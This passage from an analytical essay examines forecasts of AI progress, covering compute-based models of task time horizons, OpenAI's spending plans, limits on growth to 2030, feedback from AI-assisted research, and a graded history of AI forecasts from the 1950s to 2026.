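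To check the first part of the model, they used two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods and varied the compute. If γ is constant, a graph of horizon against compute should be a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, with the same slope for both families. One slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, and 1 would be a perfect fit.)

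The points flattened somewhat at the high end, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little text for their size. When Whitfill and his co-authors replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

This is decent evidence that horizons lengthen steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. But it comes from only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. It also can't test whether experimental compute improves methods, since the methods within each family were the same. The evidence for that half of the model is that two quantities grew exponentially over the same years, as many unrelated quantities do.

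### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025 and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. Reaching an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years.

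Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The delays also grow if γ falls as models get larger, as the flattening in the data might suggest. With a curve that allows for this, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. This curve also fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though more flexible curves almost always fit better.

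The calculation can be repeated with newer figures. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes twice as long.

| Doubling time before any slowdown | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months (early 2028) | 47 months (early 2030) |
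| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 27 months (mid-2028) |

The choice of trend matters about as much as the slowdown. If compute growth halves, the four-month trend gives nearly the same date as the seven-month trend does with no slowdown. The dates also depend on METR being able to measure such long horizons, which it has struggled to do since the spring.

### Whether compute kept pace with the faster trend

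Progress has already been faster than the model predicted. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. At a doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached 16 hours around January 2027, but Mythos Preview reached that level about ten months earlier.

In the original data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, with a doubling time of seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year. If horizons are proportional to compute in the way the model requires, the growth of research compute should recently have sped up to about that rate too.

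Research compute at the leading developers probably didn't grow eightfold a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose only 1.8-fold in 2025, or perhaps 2.7-fold in operations after allowing for better chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips. No developer publishes a yearly series for its research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe even training compute data since 2024 as scarce, so research compute at some companies may have grown much faster than these rates. But eightfold annual growth across the leading developers would be hard to fit within the world's stock of chips for long.

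New methods for training models to reason are the most likely explanation for the faster growth. They seem to have given developers a longer horizon for the same compute, either as a one-time gain or by raising γ. If the gain was one-time, the old relationship between compute and horizon should return, and the seven-month row of the table is the better guide. If γ has risen permanently, compute growth still matters as much as the model implies, but each increase in compute brings a larger improvement. A year or two of faster growth is too short to tell which happened. AI systems that help with research could also explain part of the change, which would violate the model's assumptions.

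### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has revised its plans several times since the forecast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity over about eight years. By February 2026, the target was about $600 billion through 2030, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* then reported about $750 billion after new deals with cloud companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports $856 billion from a July presentation to investors. The $1.4 trillion isn't directly comparable because it covers a period that runs past 2030.

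Raising spending from $600 billion to $856 billion is a 43% increase. If research compute were also 43% higher in every year, the conversion rate above implies that the horizon would be about 37% longer, or slightly less than half a doubling. On the seven-month trend, month-long tasks would arrive about three months earlier. The extra $256 billion makes so little difference because the horizon in this model depends on the percentage increase in compute, and 43% is a small increase.

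Much of this money also won't go to research. The totals include the cost of running models for customers, which the Whitfill model leaves out. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports expected training costs of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, which is closer to what the model needs. That forecast is older, though, and its estimate of OpenAI's cash burn is more than twice the one in the July presentation.

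The yearly growth in spending matters more for the forecast than the total. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports the presentation's revenue forecasts, which rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. If spending on compute grew at the same rate and chips improved 1.5-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year. That is slower than the 3.3-fold growth behind the seven-month trend, so the doubling time would lengthen to between eight and nine months even as spending rose.

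OpenAI can't pay for these plans from its own revenue. It expects to take in $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and spend $856 billion on compute and $262 billion on everything else. It has postponed the stock market listing it had planned for autumn 2026, and the $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028. The forecast therefore depends on what investors will believe about AI then.

### GATE and the choice of a single measure

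The Whitfill model takes a spending path as given, while *GATE*, an economic model from Epoch AI, also accounts for why people would invest. In GATE, investment in chips and research produces effective compute, which automates tasks that people now do. Automation raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

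GATE uses the research equation twice, once for chips and once for software, and limits how efficient each can become. It also lets developers trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. Using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, but only up to a point, because a model that is far too small for a task will fail however long it runs.

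*GATE* treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capability, meaning that once a forecaster knows it, other details about the developers' methods add nothing to the forecast. Scaling experiments provide good evidence for the weaker claim that compute predicts a language model's loss very well and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. But these findings mostly concern reaching known levels of performance with less compute.

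The main objection, noted earlier and also raised by GATE's developers, is that effective compute doesn't distinguish making old abilities cheaper from creating new ones. Suppose one research team halves the cost of running a chatbot and another finds a way for a model to keep learning on the job. The first team's work might count for more under a single measure, even if the second team's method let AI do many more jobs. Adding a second measure to the model wouldn't fix this, because nobody knows how to predict which kind of improvement a given amount of research will produce.

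The objection is particularly serious for the claim that much larger gains will follow. In GATE, the user supplies the amount of effective compute that would automate every task and sets how far below that amount automation begins, which determines whether automation comes gradually or all at once. GATE then calculates investment and output, but the size of the gains from more compute is one of the assumptions. Its developers describe the compute needed for automation as highly uncertain.

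GATE is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. It can show, for instance, how much a forecast changes if chip factories expand slowly or if the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest of the economy. Its simplifications mostly make AI progress look smoother than it is likely to be. The model assumes that a planner makes the investment decisions, so it leaves out competition between companies, overbuilding during booms and loss of access to credit.

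### Limits on growth to 2030

Carey thought the limit on available money would end the 2018 trend, and spending is approaching that limit again. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept raising their capital expenditure by about 75% a year from the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026, their combined spending would reach nearly $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of annual US economic output. Investors would finance that only if AI were already raising output or profits enormously. Spending growth will therefore probably slow before 2030 unless AI becomes much more valuable first.

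Chip supply has grown faster than some forecasters expected. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use an estimate that splits the yearly growth in compute for AI developers into three factors:

1.35 (more chips) × 1.65 (better chips) × 1.5 (a larger share for AI developers) ≈ 3.4

The first two factors imply that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold growth, so factories have done better than estimated.

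AI developers' share of the world's AI compute can't keep rising for long in either case. If it started at 40% and grew 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 100% in a little over two years. After that, on Kumar and Manning's figures, their compute would grow only 2.25-fold a year, about a third slower in logarithmic terms. Under the Whitfill model, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten and a half months.

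Electricity is harder to quantify. OpenAI's earlier plan for 30 gigawatts would take enough power for about 25 million US homes. Local opposition to building data centres has also become an obstacle. At least 20 US projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is small compared with the $730 billion planned for 2026 alone, but a project that moves elsewhere can lose a year or more.

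A single training run may hit technical limits before the industry runs out of chips. Besides the communication problem that Lohn and Musser described, some steps can't begin until others finish, so extra chips eventually stop helping. *GATE* cites an estimate that the problem becomes severe between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, they would reach the lower end of that range around mid-2027 and the upper end in 2031 or 2032. Developers could still spend more on experiments, on post-training split into many separate pieces, or on running models for longer.

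Researchers disagree most about data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the analyst Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If so, part of the gain in efficiency depends on data that chips alone can't produce. Filtering out poor text gives a one-time boost, but developers can keep buying expert answers and building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues think systems may be able to generate much of the data they need by acting in simulations and in the real world. As with the game-playing systems, this should work best where a computer can check the result.

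Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, better chips and methods would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that now takes $1 billion of compute would cost about $250,000 after six years. This would make today's abilities far more widely available without adding new ones.

How much the best models would improve in that case depends on what drives improvements in methods. Under the earlier estimates, spending grows 2.5-fold a year, chips improve 1.5-fold and methods improve threefold. If methods kept improving at that rate regardless of spending, a complete stop in spending growth would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about eleven months. If methods improved only as fast as experimental compute allowed, as in the Whitfill model, the doubling time would lengthen to about 23 months. The evidence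 doesn't yet show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, presents three plausible outcomes by 2030 rather than a single forecast. AI progress could slow or level off, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate sharply. Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, while progress could accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

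### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research effort could grow without more people, and better systems would then produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill, ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that:

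return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper puts the return to research, λ ÷ β, at 1 and estimates the last term at 6.5, so a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so for the product to exceed 1, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

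They then estimate the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI tools helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required a more than ninefold gain.

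The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and his co-authors say. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. METR's earlier experiment showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Engineering is also only part of research, and more productive engineers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

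But the threshold could also be too high. It is based on an estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year, but other estimates are sixfold or tenfold. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be higher, and the threshold would fall to about 9% a point with the sixfold estimate or 7% with the tenfold one. With the tenfold estimate and the engineers' own figure for their productivity, the feedback would already be strong enough. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

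The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI assistance probably helped more at the end of that period than at the start. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a later study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Such acceleration is consistent with the estimate that feedback is below the threshold, because progress can speed up while feedback is getting stronger, even if it would slow down again without more people and compute.

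Feedback below the threshold still raises the return on investment. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.6. If extra spending improves efficiency by 1%, the better models eventually add another 0.6%, that gain adds a little over 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So AI assistance may make each dollar of research spending achieve more long before it makes spending unnecessary.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which automation raises economic output and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped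 it. The simulation also assumes that AI can do all of software research, which is the hardest part.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because more of the work is repeated or wasted as developers add AI agents and compute to a problem. This would be a low value of λ in the research equation. Large research teams in other industries do duplicate work, which supports the argument, but nobody has measured how much this happens in groups of AI agents.

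Better methods may also need more compute before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency exceeds training compute, further discoveries add nothing until training compute grows. Evidence that recent methods help large models more than small ones supports this idea. But it might only show that researchers designed methods for the large computers they expected to have, and could have found others if compute had been scarce.

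An acceleration could also be confined to part of what AI systems do. Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step came to need no compute, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. AI systems are best at improving things that a computer can test quickly, such as the speed of code, and they may help much less with judging which research questions are worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration is more likely in mathematics, software and similar fields than in work with no quick test of success. Scores on AI benchmarks could then rise very fast while most businesses noticed little change.

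## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting AI progress since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) finds that the common view that AI experts have always promised too much, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well, fits the period from 1956 to 1973 fairly well but not the decade after it. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced well-known predictions to their original sources.

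### The first forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines, with explosive results, by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, so his expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

Some of the most quoted predictions are less extreme than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he added in the same passage that people would keep their advantage in some manual and face-to-face jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also exaggerated what existing machines could do. It claimed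 that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon alone for months.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than a collection of quotes. About 27% said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% said 20 to 50 years, so more than half expected it by 2022. Most of those forecasts were probably too early, but 42% of respondents chose more than 50 years.

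Optimism was common but far from unanimous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the AI methods of the time was largely right. He guesses that 40 hours of study would have led him to side with the sceptics, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. Most early AI publications gave no dates, so the surviving predictions come mainly from people optimistic enough to make them.

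### The funding boom of the 1980s

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become careful about predicting when advances would come, and some governments had cut funding for the field. The United States stopped paying for machine translation research after a critical report in 1966, and Britain ended support for AI at all but two universities after another in 1973. People often call this period the first AI winter, but historians disagree about how severe it was, and one describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

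Much of the new money in the early 1980s went to expert systems. These programs copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area by following rules that programmers write after interviewing the specialist. The first commercial success, R1, configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

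In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut. In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build military systems such as a driverless land vehicle and an assistant for pilots. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This growth of at least a few hundredfold in eight years was far faster than the fourfold growth from 2015 to 2019.

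The early successes had led companies to expect useful programs for narrow jobs, and they mostly got them. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected human-level AI soon. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of it from 1971 to 1992, and all three compared the growth of computer power with an estimate of the brain's computing power. The government projects had larger aims and missed them. Japan's ten-year project ended without intelligent computers, and DARPA's vehicle never got beyond test drives. Many AI companies failed around the end of the decade, as customers found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow areas.

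This is a serious counterexample to the idea that early success and a surge of money lead to much larger gains. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a simple program that works must be on the way to a useful thinking machine. The late 2010s looked similar in some ways, since most start-up money again went to products for one industry at a time, and someone could fairly have given the same warning about AlphaGo.

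The main difference is that extra money could improve the systems of the late 2010s. They learned from examples or practice, so the same methods produced better results when developers gave them more compute and data. An expert system for medicine was no help in building one for chemistry, because programmers had to interview new specialists and write new rules. A larger budget therefore bought more expert systems of about the same quality.

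But this difference was harder to see at the time. In 1984 Minsky and fellow AI researcher Roger Schank complained that expert systems used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They were right to be cautious about expert systems, but the same complaint would have been misleading in the 2010s, when cheaper computing had also revived neural networks, another old technique.

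### What researchers expected in 2016

The best early set of forecasts to grade comes from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach them in less than a year if it chose to. These are the median dates for some of the games and practical tasks:

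| Milestone | Median date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not done by February 2023 | Late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019, but not at a full table | Roughly on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not clearly the best | Unclear |
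| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | Early 2024 | Done by February 2023 | Early |
| Write simple Python programs | Mid-2024 | Done by February 2023 | Early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Probably feasible in 2020 | Early, but disputed |

Most of the results come from Levermore (2023), who graded all 32 milestones in February 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected about nine to be met by then, and that ten had been. The researchers were most over-optimistic about games, where AI had won its famous victories, and about robotics. They underestimated how fast AI would improve at writing text and code, and there had been no comparable earlier achievement in language.

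Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner.

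This makes the researchers look well calibrated on average, but not very good at judging which milestones were more likely. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the researchers did. But Levermore found that shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, so they had some idea which would come first. He also rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse.

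Different graders can reach different conclusions about the same milestone, as happened with Atari. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, considered DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard test. The survey had said "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. Grace reasoned that researchers had chosen most of the 57 at random, so a system that could play them could probably play the rest, and she judged the milestone more likely than not to be feasible. Three years later, Levermore marked it as unmet.

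The largest errors were probably in mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, was about 2050, and their median date for AI routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals was about 2059. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, so the Putnam forecast was almost certainly more than 20 years too late. The journal forecast is harder to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the author thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but on checking found it more ambiguous.

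### Contests to predict test scores

Forecasting contests are easier to grade because forecasters give a number for a fixed date. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

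Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% even by 2025, so his own forecast would have been less accurate. He also paid Samotsvety, a group chosen for its good forecasting record, to forecast MATH results for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Forecasters had little data because researchers had tried only one or two models on MATH, and some people thought it was too hard to be worth testing models on.

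This is probably the best-known error in AI forecasting, but the forecasts were too low only because Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day they came due. If Google had released it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been slightly too high. Even then, a forecast of the date when models would reach 50% would have been several years too late.

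The next round of forecasts was more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. The median forecast from Metaculus users, in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, was 76.3%, so this time their forecast was too high. The result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast. The result depended on the rules, which banned calculators. Within about two months, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code.

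Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters (people with a strong general forecasting record), with Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is less certain because the experts and superforecasters had made forecasts for 2024, which he had to judge against Metaculus' expectations for that year. But the superforecasters had already clearly missed on one question. In their first round, they gave only a 5% chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would pass 55% by 2024, and scores passed that level a year early.

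Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a larger survey, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. The respondents were unusually confident about AI, with half expecting machines to beat people at every task by 2030, but their median forecasts were close on most of the survey's five benchmarks. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would attract scrutiny.

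The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but a forecast that tripled the correct figure would still have reached only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

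Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year doesn't show whose long-term forecast to trust. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for jobs.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress into 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gave a median 2026 forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The best result was 33%. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence forecast METR's 50% time horizon, and by early March the forecast looked clearly too low.

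### AI 2027 and the optimists

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. When the group first graded the scenario, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in a later grading it was nearer 75%. The events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029 if the pace stayed at 65%, or at the end of 2028 if it stayed at 75%.

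In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that one part of the scenario was running ahead of schedule. METR's estimates for Anthropic, which attribute most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, imply that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, a level the scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most optimistic of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

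The new comparison is much less reliable than the earlier grades, which averaged many predictions. It uses one measure at one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The forecast also moved by more than a year in three months, which is strange. The group may have been right to change its mind, but a reader who relied on the August forecast would have planned quite differently.

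In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AI by 2030, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. His own March 2025 projections, which continued the trend, were also too low. Company leaders were the main exception. What they expected in six months usually happened in six to 18 months.

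AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher picture of prominent optimists. By September 2026, this anonymous website had settled five predictions and graded one as correct, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

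### How expected dates have moved

Nobody can check forecasts of human-level AI yet, but researchers' changing answers show how they view the progress so far. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeated the 2016 survey several times. Respondents estimate when the world will reach *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that this date moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

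Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only two years over the first six years, then by 17 years over the next two or so. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers already expected many smaller milestones earlier than they had in 2016. The biggest change in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers apparently decided that they had been too cautious, but their earlier forecasts might have been right and the change an overreaction to one impressive product.

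The answers also depend heavily on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked some researchers when machines could take over every human occupation. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2098 and 2042. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong.

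It is also unclear how well the surveys' respondents represent the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. The 2024 survey may have the opposite problem. Only 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Experts also disagree widely. When a 2025 survey asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

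### Trends, judgement and the direction of error

The table compares the main graded forecasts. "Too fast" means the forecaster expected faster progress than happened. "Mixed" means forecasters could combine trends with their own judgement.

| Made | Who | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Judgement | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Too fast |
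| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Trend | Go programs overtake the best players in 2015 | 2016 | Slightly too fast |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | Judgement | About 9 of 32 milestones by February 2023 | 10 | About right |
| 2017 | General Motors | Company plan | Large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Paid rides from 2022, closed in 2024 | Too fast |
| 2018 | Greg Brockman | Trend | Largest training run grows about 200,000-fold by mid-2023 | GPT-4 used about 1/1,600 of the implied compute | Too fast |
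| 2021 | Hypermind | Mixed | MATH: 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Mixed | MMLU (exam questions): 57.1% in June 2022 | 68% | Too slow |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Mixed | Video recognition: 73.0% in June 2022 | Somewhat higher | Slightly too slow |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Mixed | Recognising altered images: 70.4% in June 2022 | Somewhat lower | Slightly too fast |
| 2022 | Hypermind | Mixed | MMLU: 72.5% in June 2023 | Much higher | Too slow |
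| 2022–23 | Metaculus users | Mixed | MATH: 76.3% in June 2023 | 69.6% | Slightly too fast |
| 2024–25 | 421 survey respondents | Mixed | RE-Bench (AI research tasks): 1.1 at end of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
| 2024–25 | The same | Mixed | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software): 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| 2024–25 | The same | Mixed | Cybench: 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2024–25 | The same | Mixed | OSWorld (using a computer): 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
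| 2024–25 | The same | Mixed | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| 2024–25 | The same | Mixed | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Judgement | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard: 14% in 2026 | 33% | Too slow |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | Scenario | *AI 2027* | About 65%, later nearer 75%, of the forecast pace | Too fast |

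Extending trends had mixed results in these cases. Yamashita's trend in computer Go beat an expert's guess, but the 2018 trend in training compute, which came from only 15 systems, misled both Brockman and Carey. Epoch AI's later compute forecast, which drew on many more systems and covered less than two years, was accurate. A trend therefore seems most reliable when it has many data points and the forecast is short.

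Judgement can help when it identifies something specific that will change the trend. In his 2023 MATH forecast, Steinhardt listed improvements that developers might make and estimated how many points each would add. Developers made most of them, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. People forecasting Cybench scores, by contrast, often mentioned how hard the test was without working out what the existing trend implied.

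Benchmark forecasters tended to be too cautious. Of the table's 12 forecasts of benchmark scores, nine were too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, nine or more would be too low about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the same people made several of the forecasts, some models set records on several tests, and two of the nine results were only just above the forecast. More strikingly, the two largest errors (MATH in 2022 and LiveCodeBench Pro Hard) were both underestimates.

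Forecasts of deployment were more often too fast, especially for self-driving cars and for AI taking over whole jobs. But many of those dates came from company leaders who were seeking investors and customers, whereas the benchmark forecasters had prizes or reputations that depended on accuracy. The revenue forecast is the clearest case of independent forecasters predicting real-world use, and it was too low by almost half. Selling a chatbot subscription is much easier than replacing a driver, so "deployment" may be too broad a category to have one typical error.

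Nineteen forecasts are too few to settle these questions, and they are not a random sample. People remember the MATH forecast and Simon's because they were so wrong. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a collection of 65 older forecasts of human-level AI. About 70% of them came from the first AI scientists, one circle of futurists, and a series of interviews by a single person.

All the graded contests also cover 2021 to 2026, when developers kept increasing the compute they put into their best models. Forecasters who expected too little progress would have been repeatedly corrected in those years, and many have since raised their forecasts. No comparable record exists from a period when compute growth slowed sharply, so nobody knows whether forecasters who learned from this boom would notice its end any sooner than investors did in the 1980s.
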